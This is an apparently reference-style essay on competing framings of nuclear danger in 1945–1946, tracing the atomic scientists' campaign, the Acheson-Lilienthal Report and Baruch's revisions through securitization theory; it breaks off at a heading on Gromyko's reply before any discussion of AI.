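# The Bomb or the Soviet Union as the Threat: Competing Framings in the Early Nuclear Age, and What They Suggest for AI

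## What does it mean to treat the bomb, or the Soviet Union, as the threat?

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. Within two years, its wartime alliance with the Soviet Union had broken down and the Cold War had begun. There were two accounts of the danger in American politics over the following decades. In the first, called the bomb-as-threat framing below, nuclear weapons endangered everyone, whoever held them, and governments had to bring them under joint control. In the second, called the Soviet-threat framing, the danger was the Soviet Union, and American nuclear strength protected against it.

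Both framings were present in the Truman administration in 1946. On June 14 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal for international control, which meant placing atomic energy and weapons under an international authority or binding agreement. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the delegates. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, a paper by Lewis-Jones on threats to human survival, opens with this line. In September Clark Clifford, Truman's special counsel, gave the president a secret report on relations with Moscow. Clifford advised that the United States be ready to wage atomic and biological war, and that it refuse to consider any proposal for disarmament (the reduction or abolition of weapons) while Soviet aggression remained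 possible. Both men understood what the bomb could do to a city, but Baruch took this as a reason to put the weapon under international control, while Clifford took it as a reason to keep the American lead.

The main events up to the first treaty that restricted nuclear testing are these:

- **1945:** The United States builds, tests and uses the atomic bomb.
- **1946:** Baruch presents his plan in June, and the Soviet Union declines it. In August Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which closes American nuclear knowledge even to allies.
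- **1949:** Twelve Western states found the NATO alliance in April. The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in August.
- **1950:** Truman orders work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January. The Korean War begins in June.
- **1952–1953:** The United States explodes a hydrogen device, and the Soviet Union tests a thermonuclear weapon nine months later.
- **1954:** An American test at Bikini Atoll scatters radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew.
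- **1958–1961:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspend testing, until Moscow resumes.
- **1962:** The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers close to nuclear war.
- **1963:** The three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground.

Public alarm about the bomb rose and fell. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, describes a first wave of broad concern that lasted only a few years before people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. Concern about the bomb returned in later campaigns.

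### How a danger becomes a matter of security

Scholars of international relations call the step that Baruch and Clifford each took securitization, which means presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would normally refuse. Ole Wæver developed the idea in the late 1980s, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes their requirement that issues be "staged as existential threats to a referent object by a securitizing actor", who thereby wins backing for emergency measures outside the usual rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes their shorter description, "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

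An analyst who uses the theory therefore looks for a speaker, a thing to protect (the "referent object"), a threat, an exceptional measure and an audience. The referent object may be a nation or the whole of humanity. The audience is whoever must assent to the claim, such as Congress, voters, allies or a ruling party. In Clifford's report, the referent object was the United States, the threat was Soviet aggression, the measure was readiness for atomic war, and the audience was Truman alone. For Baruch, the referent object was mankind and the threat was the weapon. He asked for an international authority with powers that no great power had yet conceded to anyone. His audience was the other eleven governments on the commission and the United States Senate, whose consent any treaty would have needed.

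*Securing our Survival (SOS)* (Dalaqua, 2011) traces the theory's view of language to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances perform an act rather than just describe a state of affairs. A couple who say "I do" at a lawful wedding change their legal position by saying it. Wæver argued that talk of security works similarly, because a claim about survival changes what a government may do once the right people accept it. Speakers who make such claims tend to describe a threat to existence, demand haste and offer a way out, and they need not use the word "security". Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde stated the reasoning as "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". Baruch's choice between the quick and the dead fits this reasoning almost exactly.

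Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) reports that Wæver compares making a claim of this kind to raising a bet, because the speaker lifts an issue to the level of survival and risks losing credibility if nobody follows. A successful claim also constrains a government, which cannot easily treat something it has declared a matter of survival as ordinary business the next year.

The theory is least settled on who has to accept the claim that something is a threat. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* describes Mark Salter's distinction between popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, which have different expectations, and Paul Roe's distinction between moral support and a formal mandate. Roe uses the example of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair had Parliament's formal agreement but not the public's moral support. The difference matters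 for the early nuclear age because an American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, and an American weapons program needs funding approved by both houses of Congress. Scientists who filled lecture halls in 1946 could win over a popular audience without securing either vote.

### Speaking for humanity

Most early applications of securitization theory concerned states or nations. When Buzan and Wæver took up the larger scale in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they recalled why their group, the Copenhagen School, had expected most securitization to happen at the middle level of world politics, among states and similar units. Such units can easily cast each other as threats. A speaker who says humanity is in danger has trouble finding an audience, because no parliament or treasury is accountable to humanity as a whole. But a speaker who warned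 about the Soviet Union could appeal directly to an American president and Congress with the power to act.

Macrosecuritization is Buzan and Wæver's term for securitization on a scale above the state, such as on behalf of humanity or a bloc. A powerful macrosecuritization groups smaller conflicts under it and ranks them. During the Cold War, governments and movements in many regions recast local conflicts as parts of the struggle between East and West, which gave those conflicts a significance, and often a supply of weapons, that they would otherwise have lacked. Buzan and Wæver compare macrosecuritizations by the size of the referent object, the number of policy fields the claim organizes, and the amount of support it wins. A claim with little support still counts as a macrosecuritization, but a weak one.

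They also sort these claims by the kind of universal belief behind them, and Vuori lists four kinds. An inclusive universalism offers everyone a better way of life, as Marxism does. An exclusive one claims superior rights for one group, as Nazism did. The third kind defends the existing international order, and the fourth points to a physical threat to humanity or the planet. Buzan and Wæver treat the Cold War as two rival macrosecuritizations, one for each camp, both claiming to offer a model for all mankind. The movement against nuclear weapons is of the fourth kind, based on a physical threat.

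Buzan and Wæver, quoted by Dalaqua, call that movement a "durable and in some ways influential minority macrosecuritisation". Its supporters were mostly opposition groups in civil society, which tied the bomb to related worries such as the environmental damage from testing. By Buzan and Wæver's account, governments came to treat the spread of nuclear weapons to further countries as a threat and built a treaty system against it, but the movement failed to convince them to outlaw the weapons they already had. The success is ambiguous, because the two superpowers had an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whatever they thought about the survival of mankind.

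### The two framings side by side

| | Bomb-as-threat framing | Soviet-threat framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Referent object** | Humanity, or civilization | The United States, its allies and their way of life |
| **Threat** | Nuclear weapons in anyone's hands, America's included | Soviet power and the spread of communism |
| **Remedy** | International control, disarmament, limits on testing | A nuclear lead, secrecy, alliances, and deterrence (preventing attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation) |
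| **Typical speakers** | Atomic scientists, advocates of world government, campaigners against testing | Military planners, presidential advisers, leaders in Congress |

The remedies in the columns often conflict. A country cannot, for example, both keep its nuclear knowledge secret and hand it to an international authority. The beliefs, however, are compatible. Someone may think that both Stalin and the bomb are dangerous, and may even think the bomb is dangerous because Stalin is, since a weapon that can end a civilization is worse when there is a ruthless rival. Hans Morgenthau and John Herz, whom Vuori names as prominent political realists, started from power and rivalry between states and still warned about what nuclear weapons could do in the hands of nation-states.

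A government's position on nuclear weapons also does not reveal whether it sees the bomb itself as the threat, because it can call for disarmament on the grounds that the weapons favor its rivals. China opposes nuclear weapons, criticizes deterrence and calls for abolition, but Vuori searched Chinese official and expert statements and found no argument that the weapons physically threaten humanity or human civilization.

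Governments also speak in one framing and act on the other, so their speeches alone can mislead. Baruch's proposal to the United Nations treated the bomb as the threat. Within weeks, on July 1, 1946, while the proposal was still under discussion, the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. Kennedy's government did the reverse in 1963. He denounced the communist system in West Berlin in June, and his government signed the test ban with the Soviet Union in August.

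### How much of this is only words?

The main objection to securitization theory is that it underrates material danger and material interest. Realists, as *'Securitization' revisited* summarizes them, hold that insecurity comes from things that are objectively threatening. Even Thierry Balzacq, who works with the theory, remarks in a passage Dalaqua quotes that nothing he says about a typhoon would change what a typhoon is. The same is true of a hydrogen bomb, and it was true of the Soviet army in central Europe. In moral philosophy, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* holds that a duty to securitize cannot depend simply on what actors believe about a threat, which makes sense only if some dangers exist before anyone speaks of them. The objection from interest is that a state with a monopoly on a weapon will find reasons to keep it, while a state without the weapon will find reasons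 to abolish it, and both will talk of survival to justify a choice they have already made.

Vuori writes that threats "do not come with labels". Somebody has to say what is in danger and what should be done about it. Material facts still matter. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde include the features of the threat itself, along with the speaker's authority, among what they call facilitating conditions, the circumstances that help a claim succeed. The bomb's destructive power made it easier to present as a danger to mankind than almost anything before it. But that power did not determine what policy should follow, since in 1946 officials of the same government, who knew the same facts about the bomb, drew incompatible policies from them.

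The answer about interest is weaker. The American interest in 1946 did need interpreting. Since the atomic monopoly was bound to end, people could argue for holding on to it or for bargaining while there was still something to trade. Securitization theory describes that argument well but does little to predict who will win it. The outcome has to be explained some other way, for instance by Nathan Sears's theory that rivalry between great powers defeats claims made on behalf of humanity. The vocabulary of securitization is useful even to a reader who thinks interest decides most things, because it separates what people said was in danger from what they did about it.

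### When does a framing count as accepted?

Theorists have no firm test of whether an issue has been securitized. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that this happens only when the audience accepts the issue as securitized, but *'Securitization' revisited* finds their signs of acceptance vague and hard to check. Dalaqua also points to an inconsistency, since some passages require a government to adopt exceptional measures and others require only permission to break the normal rules. One scholar has proposed a change of policy as the indicator, but that leaves open how large the change must be. Vuori adds that a movement's leader may convince thousands of people that something threatens their survival and still fail to gain the authority to do anything about it.

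This reference therefore uses its own four-degree scale for how far a framing was taken up. At the first degree, someone voices the framing, as Baruch did when he addressed the commission. At the second, its audience endorses it, for example by a vote or in opinion polls. At the third, officials write it into policy, in a directive or a negotiating position. At the fourth, a government lets it bind its own side and gives something up as a result. Only the fourth counts here as acceptance. Clifford's report reached the first degree when he delivered it, and stayed there until the government took on the kind of burdens he recommended.

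The test applies to both framings, though one passes it more easily. A government that acts on the Soviet threat has to raise taxes, conscript soldiers and promise to fight for its allies. These are real burdens, but they also leave it with more soldiers, more weapons and more authority at home. Claims on behalf of humanity tend to have the opposite effect, as Vuori notes of the campaign against nuclear weapons, because they can undermine the sovereignty of the states that are supposed to accept them. A nuclear power that treated the bomb as the threat would have to give up some of its freedom to build, test or use it.

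The sacrifice also has to be made because of the framing, and motives are hard to establish. A government that stops testing in the atmosphere because it has already learned what it needs from such tests has given up very little, even if its leaders say they stopped for the sake of mankind.

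## How did the atomic scientists argue that the bomb itself was the danger?

Some of the people building the bomb were the first to describe it as a danger to everyone. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British mission to the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led program to make an atomic bomb. In a 1964 lecture published in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023), Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled that Bohr expected an arms race because the alliance with the Soviet Union would break down after the war and bombs would become easier to build. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin while the two countries were still allies. The Soviet Union would get a share in the science and its industrial uses, and in return every country would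 open to the others anything that might threaten them.

Bohr argued to both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 that the bomb itself was the danger. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt that July, which warned that without agreement the weapon could become "a perpetual menace to human security", whatever temporary advantage it gave. In March 1945 he added that if the United States waited until its preparations were far advanced, an offer of joint control would look like "an attempt at coercion", and no great nation would accept it.

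Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly, and by Oppenheimer's account Bohr could hardly talk. Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, tried again in writing on May 22. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but when the two leaders met at Hyde Park in September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr had proposed a private talk with Stalin, not an announcement to the world, and Oppenheimer blamed the outcome on a misunderstanding. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Churchill, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, expected the bomb to keep the Soviet Union in check and secure American and British dominance. He therefore had reason to refuse even a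 proposal he fully understood.

Others closer to the project trusted Bohr more. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. But Groves reached the opposite conclusion from Bohr about the weapon. On April 23, 1945, eleven days after Roosevelt's death, Groves advised in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States' future would be "much safer" and peace more likely if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Two days later, Stimson told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that the country almost certainly could not keep sole control of the weapon indefinitely.

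### The Franck Report

In June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's Chicago branch, on the findings of the government committee considering the bomb's future. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the flurry of activity that followed. A committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, finished a report within days. Its members included Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had urged the government to start a bomb program, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote the draft.

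Historians remember *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) mainly for opposing a surprise attack on Japan. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The main reason was that if the United States prepared such a weapon in secret and released it without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe after the war that Americans wanted to abolish it.

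The committee was writing for the secretary of war, and much of its case rested on American interests. The United States had concentrated its industry and people in a few large cities, so it had more to lose than a country that had scattered them. The committee also argued that even an official who thought international control was hopeless should hold the bomb back, because revealing it would start the race sooner and shorten the American lead. It therefore presented the bomb to Washington as a threat to both humanity and the United States, and a reader could accept the argument about the United States without caring much about the danger to humanity.

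The government did not adopt the proposal for a demonstration. Oppenheimer recalled that he and three other scientific advisers recommended talking to the allies about the future before using the bomb, and that the government's committee agreed. At Potsdam in July, Truman remarked to Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

### The argument, step by step

After Hiroshima the scientists could make their case in public. It usually ran as follows:

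1. The bomb depends on no secret that a country can keep for long.
2. There is no adequate defence against it.
3. The American monopoly will therefore be short, and will not bring safety while it lasts.
4. Without an agreement, other countries will build bombs and a race will follow.
5. Only common control can make anyone safe.

Franck and colleagues based the claim about secrecy on what physicists abroad already knew. They wrote that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. In the fall of 1945 a group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago went further in a statement printed in TIME's *international heads up*. The group said the greatest secret had been that a bomb could be built at all, and that the whole world now knew it. Events largely bore this out, although some secrets were still worth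 stealing. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and Soviet designers copied it for their first test. But the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two.

The scientists were right that there was no defence against the bomb, at least in the narrow sense that no country has yet built a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack. They were less convincing about deterrence. Franck and colleagues thought that a rival who feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be overwhelmingly tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities. No such attack came during the Cold War. Deterrence may explain this, but the Cuban crisis is a reason not to rule out luck as part of the explanation. The only other protection the committee could think of was to disperse American industry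 and population until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking, and it admitted that the difficulties were staggering. It based its calculations on a 20,000-ton bomb, and the hydrogen device of 1952, about five hundred times as powerful, soon made them obsolete.

The length of the monopoly is the easiest claim to check, because several people put numbers on it.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
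|---|---|---|
| Bush and James Conant, his colleague in wartime science policy | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years for others to overcome the American head start, eight or ten to draw even |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years |
| **What happened** | August 1949 | The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the first American test |

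Groves based his figure on the uranium supply. He was buying up the world's uranium through an Anglo-American trust, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 percent of output. He treated the effort as a state secret, so outsiders could not examine his reasoning and he could dismiss critics as uninformed. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to him. The Chicago committee had already rejected the uranium argument because it thought a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was unlikely to lack substantial deposits.

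The scientists were less accurate about what would happen next. The Soviet arsenal did not match the American one in eight or ten years. It remained smaller until the 1970s, so policymakers who wanted a long American lead in numbers got one.

A race followed, much as the scientists had predicted. Franck and colleagues expected it to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and the use of the bomb led the Soviet Union to speed up its program and Britain to restart its own. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. It is less clear that an agreement would have prevented this, because the Soviet program was already under way when Bohr first spoke to Roosevelt.

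The argument is most open to attack at its last step. The earlier steps, if true, establish that the bomb was dangerous and that the United States could not keep it to itself, but not that common control was available. Common control required the Soviet government to accept inspectors on its territory, and Franck and colleagues passed over this difficulty when they wrote that only "lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. They also put some hope in denaturing, or mixing uranium with another isotope so that it would run a power plant but not explode, which does not work in the way they hoped. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or, with its dependable allies, exclusive supremacy in them. He and the scientists agreed that these were the alternatives, but disagreed about how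 long supremacy would last and which alternative was unrealistic.

### From the laboratories to Congress

In the fall of 1945, scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and other project sites formed associations that joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists. William Higinbotham, a Los Alamos physicist, then opened a wider body, the Federation of American Scientists, to all scientists. Some of his colleagues objected because they feared losing the special standing they had from working on the bomb (Federation of American Scientists, 2007). In Chicago, Rabinowitch and a colleague started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 to warn of the weapon's effects. From 1947 its cover carried a clock set a few minutes before midnight.

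The scientists' best-known publication was *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback that Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946) wrote for the general public. It sold a hundred thousand copies. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) had used the slogan in its headline twelve days after Hiroshima. The book's table of contents resembles the argument above, with essays titled "There is no defence", "How close is the danger?" and "An atomic arms race and its alternatives". In another essay, Szilard asked whether inspection could avert a race. The contributors also included H. H. Arnold, the commanding general of the Army Air Forces, which made it harder to dismiss the book as the work of pacifists.

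The first political fight was over a domestic law. In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Scientists objected that it would put their field under military rule. They also feared that other countries would take such a law as a sign that America meant to go on making bombs. According to the historian Jessica Wang, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, some thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby between October and December, while others gave interviews, radio talks and public lectures. The scientists supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which gave control to a civilian commission.

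In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the reports. Support for military control rose, and Truman, by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, refused to defend civilian control. The Senate kept McMahon's civilian commission but attached a military committee to it and tightened the secrecy rules.

The Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed in August was the scientists' clearest victory, since it kept the army from running the field. But Congress built the law around protecting atomic secrets, which was a defeat for the main argument the scientists had made to the public, that there was no lasting secret to protect.

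The scientists got further in foreign policy for a time. Domestic pressure helped to commit Truman to the principle of international control in late 1945, and Oppenheimer wrote much of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the State Department's March 1946 plan for an international atomic authority. The bomb-as-threat framing had reached the third degree on the previous section's scale, where officials write it into policy. But the scientists had no say in who would present the plan, and they could only complain when Truman chose Baruch and gave him freedom to change it.

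### Did frightening people backfire?

The scientists meant to alarm their readers. Franck and colleagues wrote that they lived with a vision of Pearl Harbor "repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every major American city. The reviewer in TIME's *Science* section called *One World or None* a "hair-raising warning" and recommended it to Americans who would like to die a natural death.

The historian Paul Boyer made the main case against this method in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). He argued that the campaign helped prepare Americans for the arms race it was meant to prevent. Frightened people want protection, and without international control, the protection available was a larger arsenal and a hard line against communism. Someone could accept nearly everything the scientists said about the bomb and still conclude that the United States should have the most bombs. In opinion polls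 in September 1945, most Americans held something close to that view. They expected other countries to build the bomb soon but still did not want to share American knowledge of it.

Military planners, however, thought that fear would help the other side. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a later Joint Chiefs report warning that impressing "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction" on democratic peoples could endanger American security while the subjects of police states remained unaware of them. If the chiefs were right, fear would have made voters less willing to fight an atomic war, which is roughly what the scientists hoped.

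Both effects are plausible, but they are hard to separate because relations with Moscow were worsening during the same months and would have made a larger arsenal attractive anyway. Boyer's argument is most persuasive about timing. Fear was useful to the scientists while governments were still discussing a joint remedy, but it worked against them once those talks stalled. Rabinowitch came close to conceding this in 1951, when he wrote that scientists trying to frighten people into reason had frightened many of them into hatred instead. The scientists could still reply that they had described the weapon accurately. They believed they knew of a danger that the rest of mankind was unaware of, and saying nothing would have left the subject to Groves.

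### Were the scientists naive?

George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, met members of the scientists' movement in the summer of 1946. "Politically, these people are as innocent as six-year-old maidens," he reported. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in which Oppenheimer said he had blood on his hands.

The charge is unfair to the scientists' view of the Soviet Union in one important respect. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin early because he was confident that the alliance would not last. Franck and colleagues wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient", and proposed that any attempt to obstruct inspectors should count as a renunciation of the treaty. The scientists could also answer that it was naive to rely on a secret that would last only a few years, and they, not the general, were right on that point.

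The charge fits their expectations of negotiation better. Bohr wrote in March 1945 that, once governments had considered the consequences of refusing, an understanding "could hardly fail to result". Szilard went as far as appealing to Stalin in print, in *To Stalin*. He published the letter in the *Bulletin* because he could not get permission to send it under the Logan Act, a 1799 law against private diplomacy, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting him anyway. Looking back in 1964, Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behavior that gave "any shred of hope" of a good response to an early approach. He still thought Bohr's advice had been sound, because following it might have cured Americans of their own delusions about secrecy and power. This defense is more modest than the one Bohr gave at the time, and better, because it does not depend on how Stalin would have responded.

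### A world government or an atomic authority?

The scientists who agreed on common control disagreed about how much it had to cover. In its opening pages, the Franck Report preferred an international authority that would make all use of force between nations impossible, but said that without one, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could still save the situation.

Albert Einstein was the most famous advocate of world government. He and others who favored it thought the root of the danger was war between sovereign states. They argued that any country that had given up its bombs could start building them again once a war began, so a treaty about uranium alone would fail when people most needed it. Supporters of a limited authority replied that a world government would take far too long to create. In the meantime, they argued, atomic weapons would be easier to control than other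 weapons because they required uranium or thorium and very large plants, which inspectors could count and watch. Franck and colleagues suggested rationing each country's ore or, if countries trusted each other more, keeping exact accounts of every pound mined.

Officials took up the limited scheme in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It required less of governments, and senators and diplomats could discuss it without first giving up on the nation-state. Calls for world government also made the rest of the movement easier to ridicule. When Einstein repeated his call in 1947 and 1948, the State Department responded that the man who had popularized the fourth dimension could think in only two.

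Bohr, who belonged to neither camp, wanted openness first, and he was unhappy with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because it did not put openness at the center. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, by then secretary of state, to propose that all countries give up their secrets, but Marshall did not. In June 1950 Bohr made the proposal public in a letter to the United Nations. He knew how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to accept. Stalin's government depended on secrecy at home as well as abroad, so a plan meant to protect everyone from the bomb would have required it to change far more than the American government, which could open its laboratories and remain much as it was.

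## What did the Baruch Plan treat as the threat, and why did it fail?

The American plan for an atomic authority began in January 1946, when Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. Three of the others were executives at General Electric, Monsanto and the New Jersey telephone company, and Oppenheimer was the only physicist. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and in a little over seven weeks wrote the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Baruch based his plan on the report, and his changes to it are the best evidence that he was guarding against the Soviet Union as well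 as the weapon, which had been the consultants' main concern.

### Why inspection was not enough

Like most people in 1946, the consultants started with the idea of a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors. They unanimously abandoned it because peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A reactor that produces heat for a power station also makes plutonium, and an inspector who finds the plutonium does not learn what its owner plans to do with it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine onward. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 of them. They would also have to question employees of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

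The consultants also doubted that able people would take such dreary work, or that auditors could keep up with a young science. An auditor could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of. The system would also increase the suspicion it was supposed to relieve, because a government that thought its neighbor was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too. The consultants wrote that "national rivalries" in atomic energy were "the heart of the difficulty". They did not base this argument on the character of any one government.

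### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed changing what the treaty prohibited. An international Atomic Development Authority would have the sole right to conduct "intrinsically dangerous" activities, meaning any that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would take over Oak Ridge and Hanford, the American plants that made bomb material, and build others. It would even research atomic explosives, so that it would learn of new dangers before any government did. Governments and companies could do other atomic work under license, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors.

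This spared inspectors from having to judge motives. A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the treaty by doing so, and the mine would be a "red light" whatever the ore was for. The idea still looks like the best in the report, because it simplified verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. A secret program would also need so many large operations to get from mine to bomb that the consultants did not believe anyone could hide them all. They wanted routine searches only for raw materials. If the Authority was suspicious of a plant it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to admit the Authority's staff.

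Two of the consultants' scientific assumptions proved wrong. They thought rich uranium deposits were confined to relatively few places. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), prospectors had found so much uranium by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The consultants also thought nobody could reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen device six years later. The second mistake mattered less to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off.

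### Why put atomic plants in other countries?

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country that hosted them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the installations on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs and would know at once what the seizure meant.

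Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States. The consultants wrote that other countries could find security only by relying on America's peaceful purposes or by developing secret atomic programs of their own. Those that "may fear us" would feel safer only once the Authority ran such plants inside their borders too. In practice, this would have required plants in the Soviet Union. It is hard to imagine Clifford, or anyone else who saw the Soviet Union as the main danger, proposing this.

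The consultants also required that the United States remain relatively secure if the arrangement collapsed. They noted that there would be atomic plants on American soil throughout the transition, which would leave the country "in a favorable position" after a breakdown. Acheson's committee went further in a letter it added when it forwarded the consultants' text, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The letter stated that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal, or even when the Authority opened. Groves was one of the letter's five signatories. Soviet diplomats later quoted the letter in the UN General Assembly, where an opponent complained that they were taking it out of context.

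### The mistake about denatured fuel

The consultants did not want the Authority to own the whole atomic power industry, as it would if it owned every reactor. They proposed supplying governments and companies with denatured fuel, the diluted material in which Franck's committee had also put some hope. They knew that a government could remove the added isotope, but they thought this would take complex plants and considerable skill. A country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. On this assumption, about half of the world's atomic power could safely be in national or private hands.

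Time called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Other readers had questions about it, and on April 9 the State Department (1946) announced that Groves had gathered leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave. Denaturing makes uranium somewhat safer, because uranium-235 in a weak enough mixture cannot explode until somebody enriches it again. It fails for plutonium, because a bomb made from mixed plutonium isotopes is less convenient but still explodes, as the United States confirmed with a test in 1962.

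Still, *Time* exaggerated. The plan's main protection was the Authority's monopoly on dangerous work, which did not depend on denaturing. But without safe fuel, the Authority would have had to run many more power stations itself or send inspectors to watch them, which the consultants had set out to avoid.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, he made the plan both more hawkish and friendlier to business. The changes that mattered most were these:

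- **The veto.** Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block its decisions. Baruch wanted no veto on atomic matters.
- **Punishment.** Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack.
- **The survey.** A survey of raw materials, those in the Soviet Union included, had to come first.
- **Private industry.** Companies would do much of the mining and refining that the consultants had reserved for the Authority.

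The demand for punishment was Baruch's clearest departure from the consultants' plan. They had designed a system of early warning that would give other countries time to act, alone or together, and had let those countries decide how. Baruch wanted to settle the response in advance. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so an atomic punishment would have been American, and Soviet officials could easily see that their country was the likely target.

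The survey was less new than Baruch's critics sometimes suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States gave up little and could still abandon the process. But much of this imbalance was already in the plan Baruch inherited, in which the consultants had made control of raw materials the Authority's first task and left American plants and bombs for later negotiation.

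Leaving uranium mines to private companies made the plan weaker against the bomb itself. If private firms could lawfully mine uranium, a mine outside the Authority's control would no longer be automatic evidence of a violation, and inspectors would again have to ask what the ore was for, a question the consultants had called almost unanswerable.

Baruch's demand for punishment could reflect fear of the bomb itself as well as of the rival, since someone worried about the bomb in anyone's hands would also want to deter a government from building it in secret. His position on the veto is better evidence of his priorities. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the right to veto sanctions was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, and a Soviet vote in the Council could not have stopped the United States from making one. Baruch was therefore risking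 the agreement for a clause that added little protection. Truman took a similar view, writing to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. The plan treated both the bomb and the rival as threats, but when precautions against the two conflicted, Truman and Baruch put the precaution against the rival first.

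### Gromyko's reply

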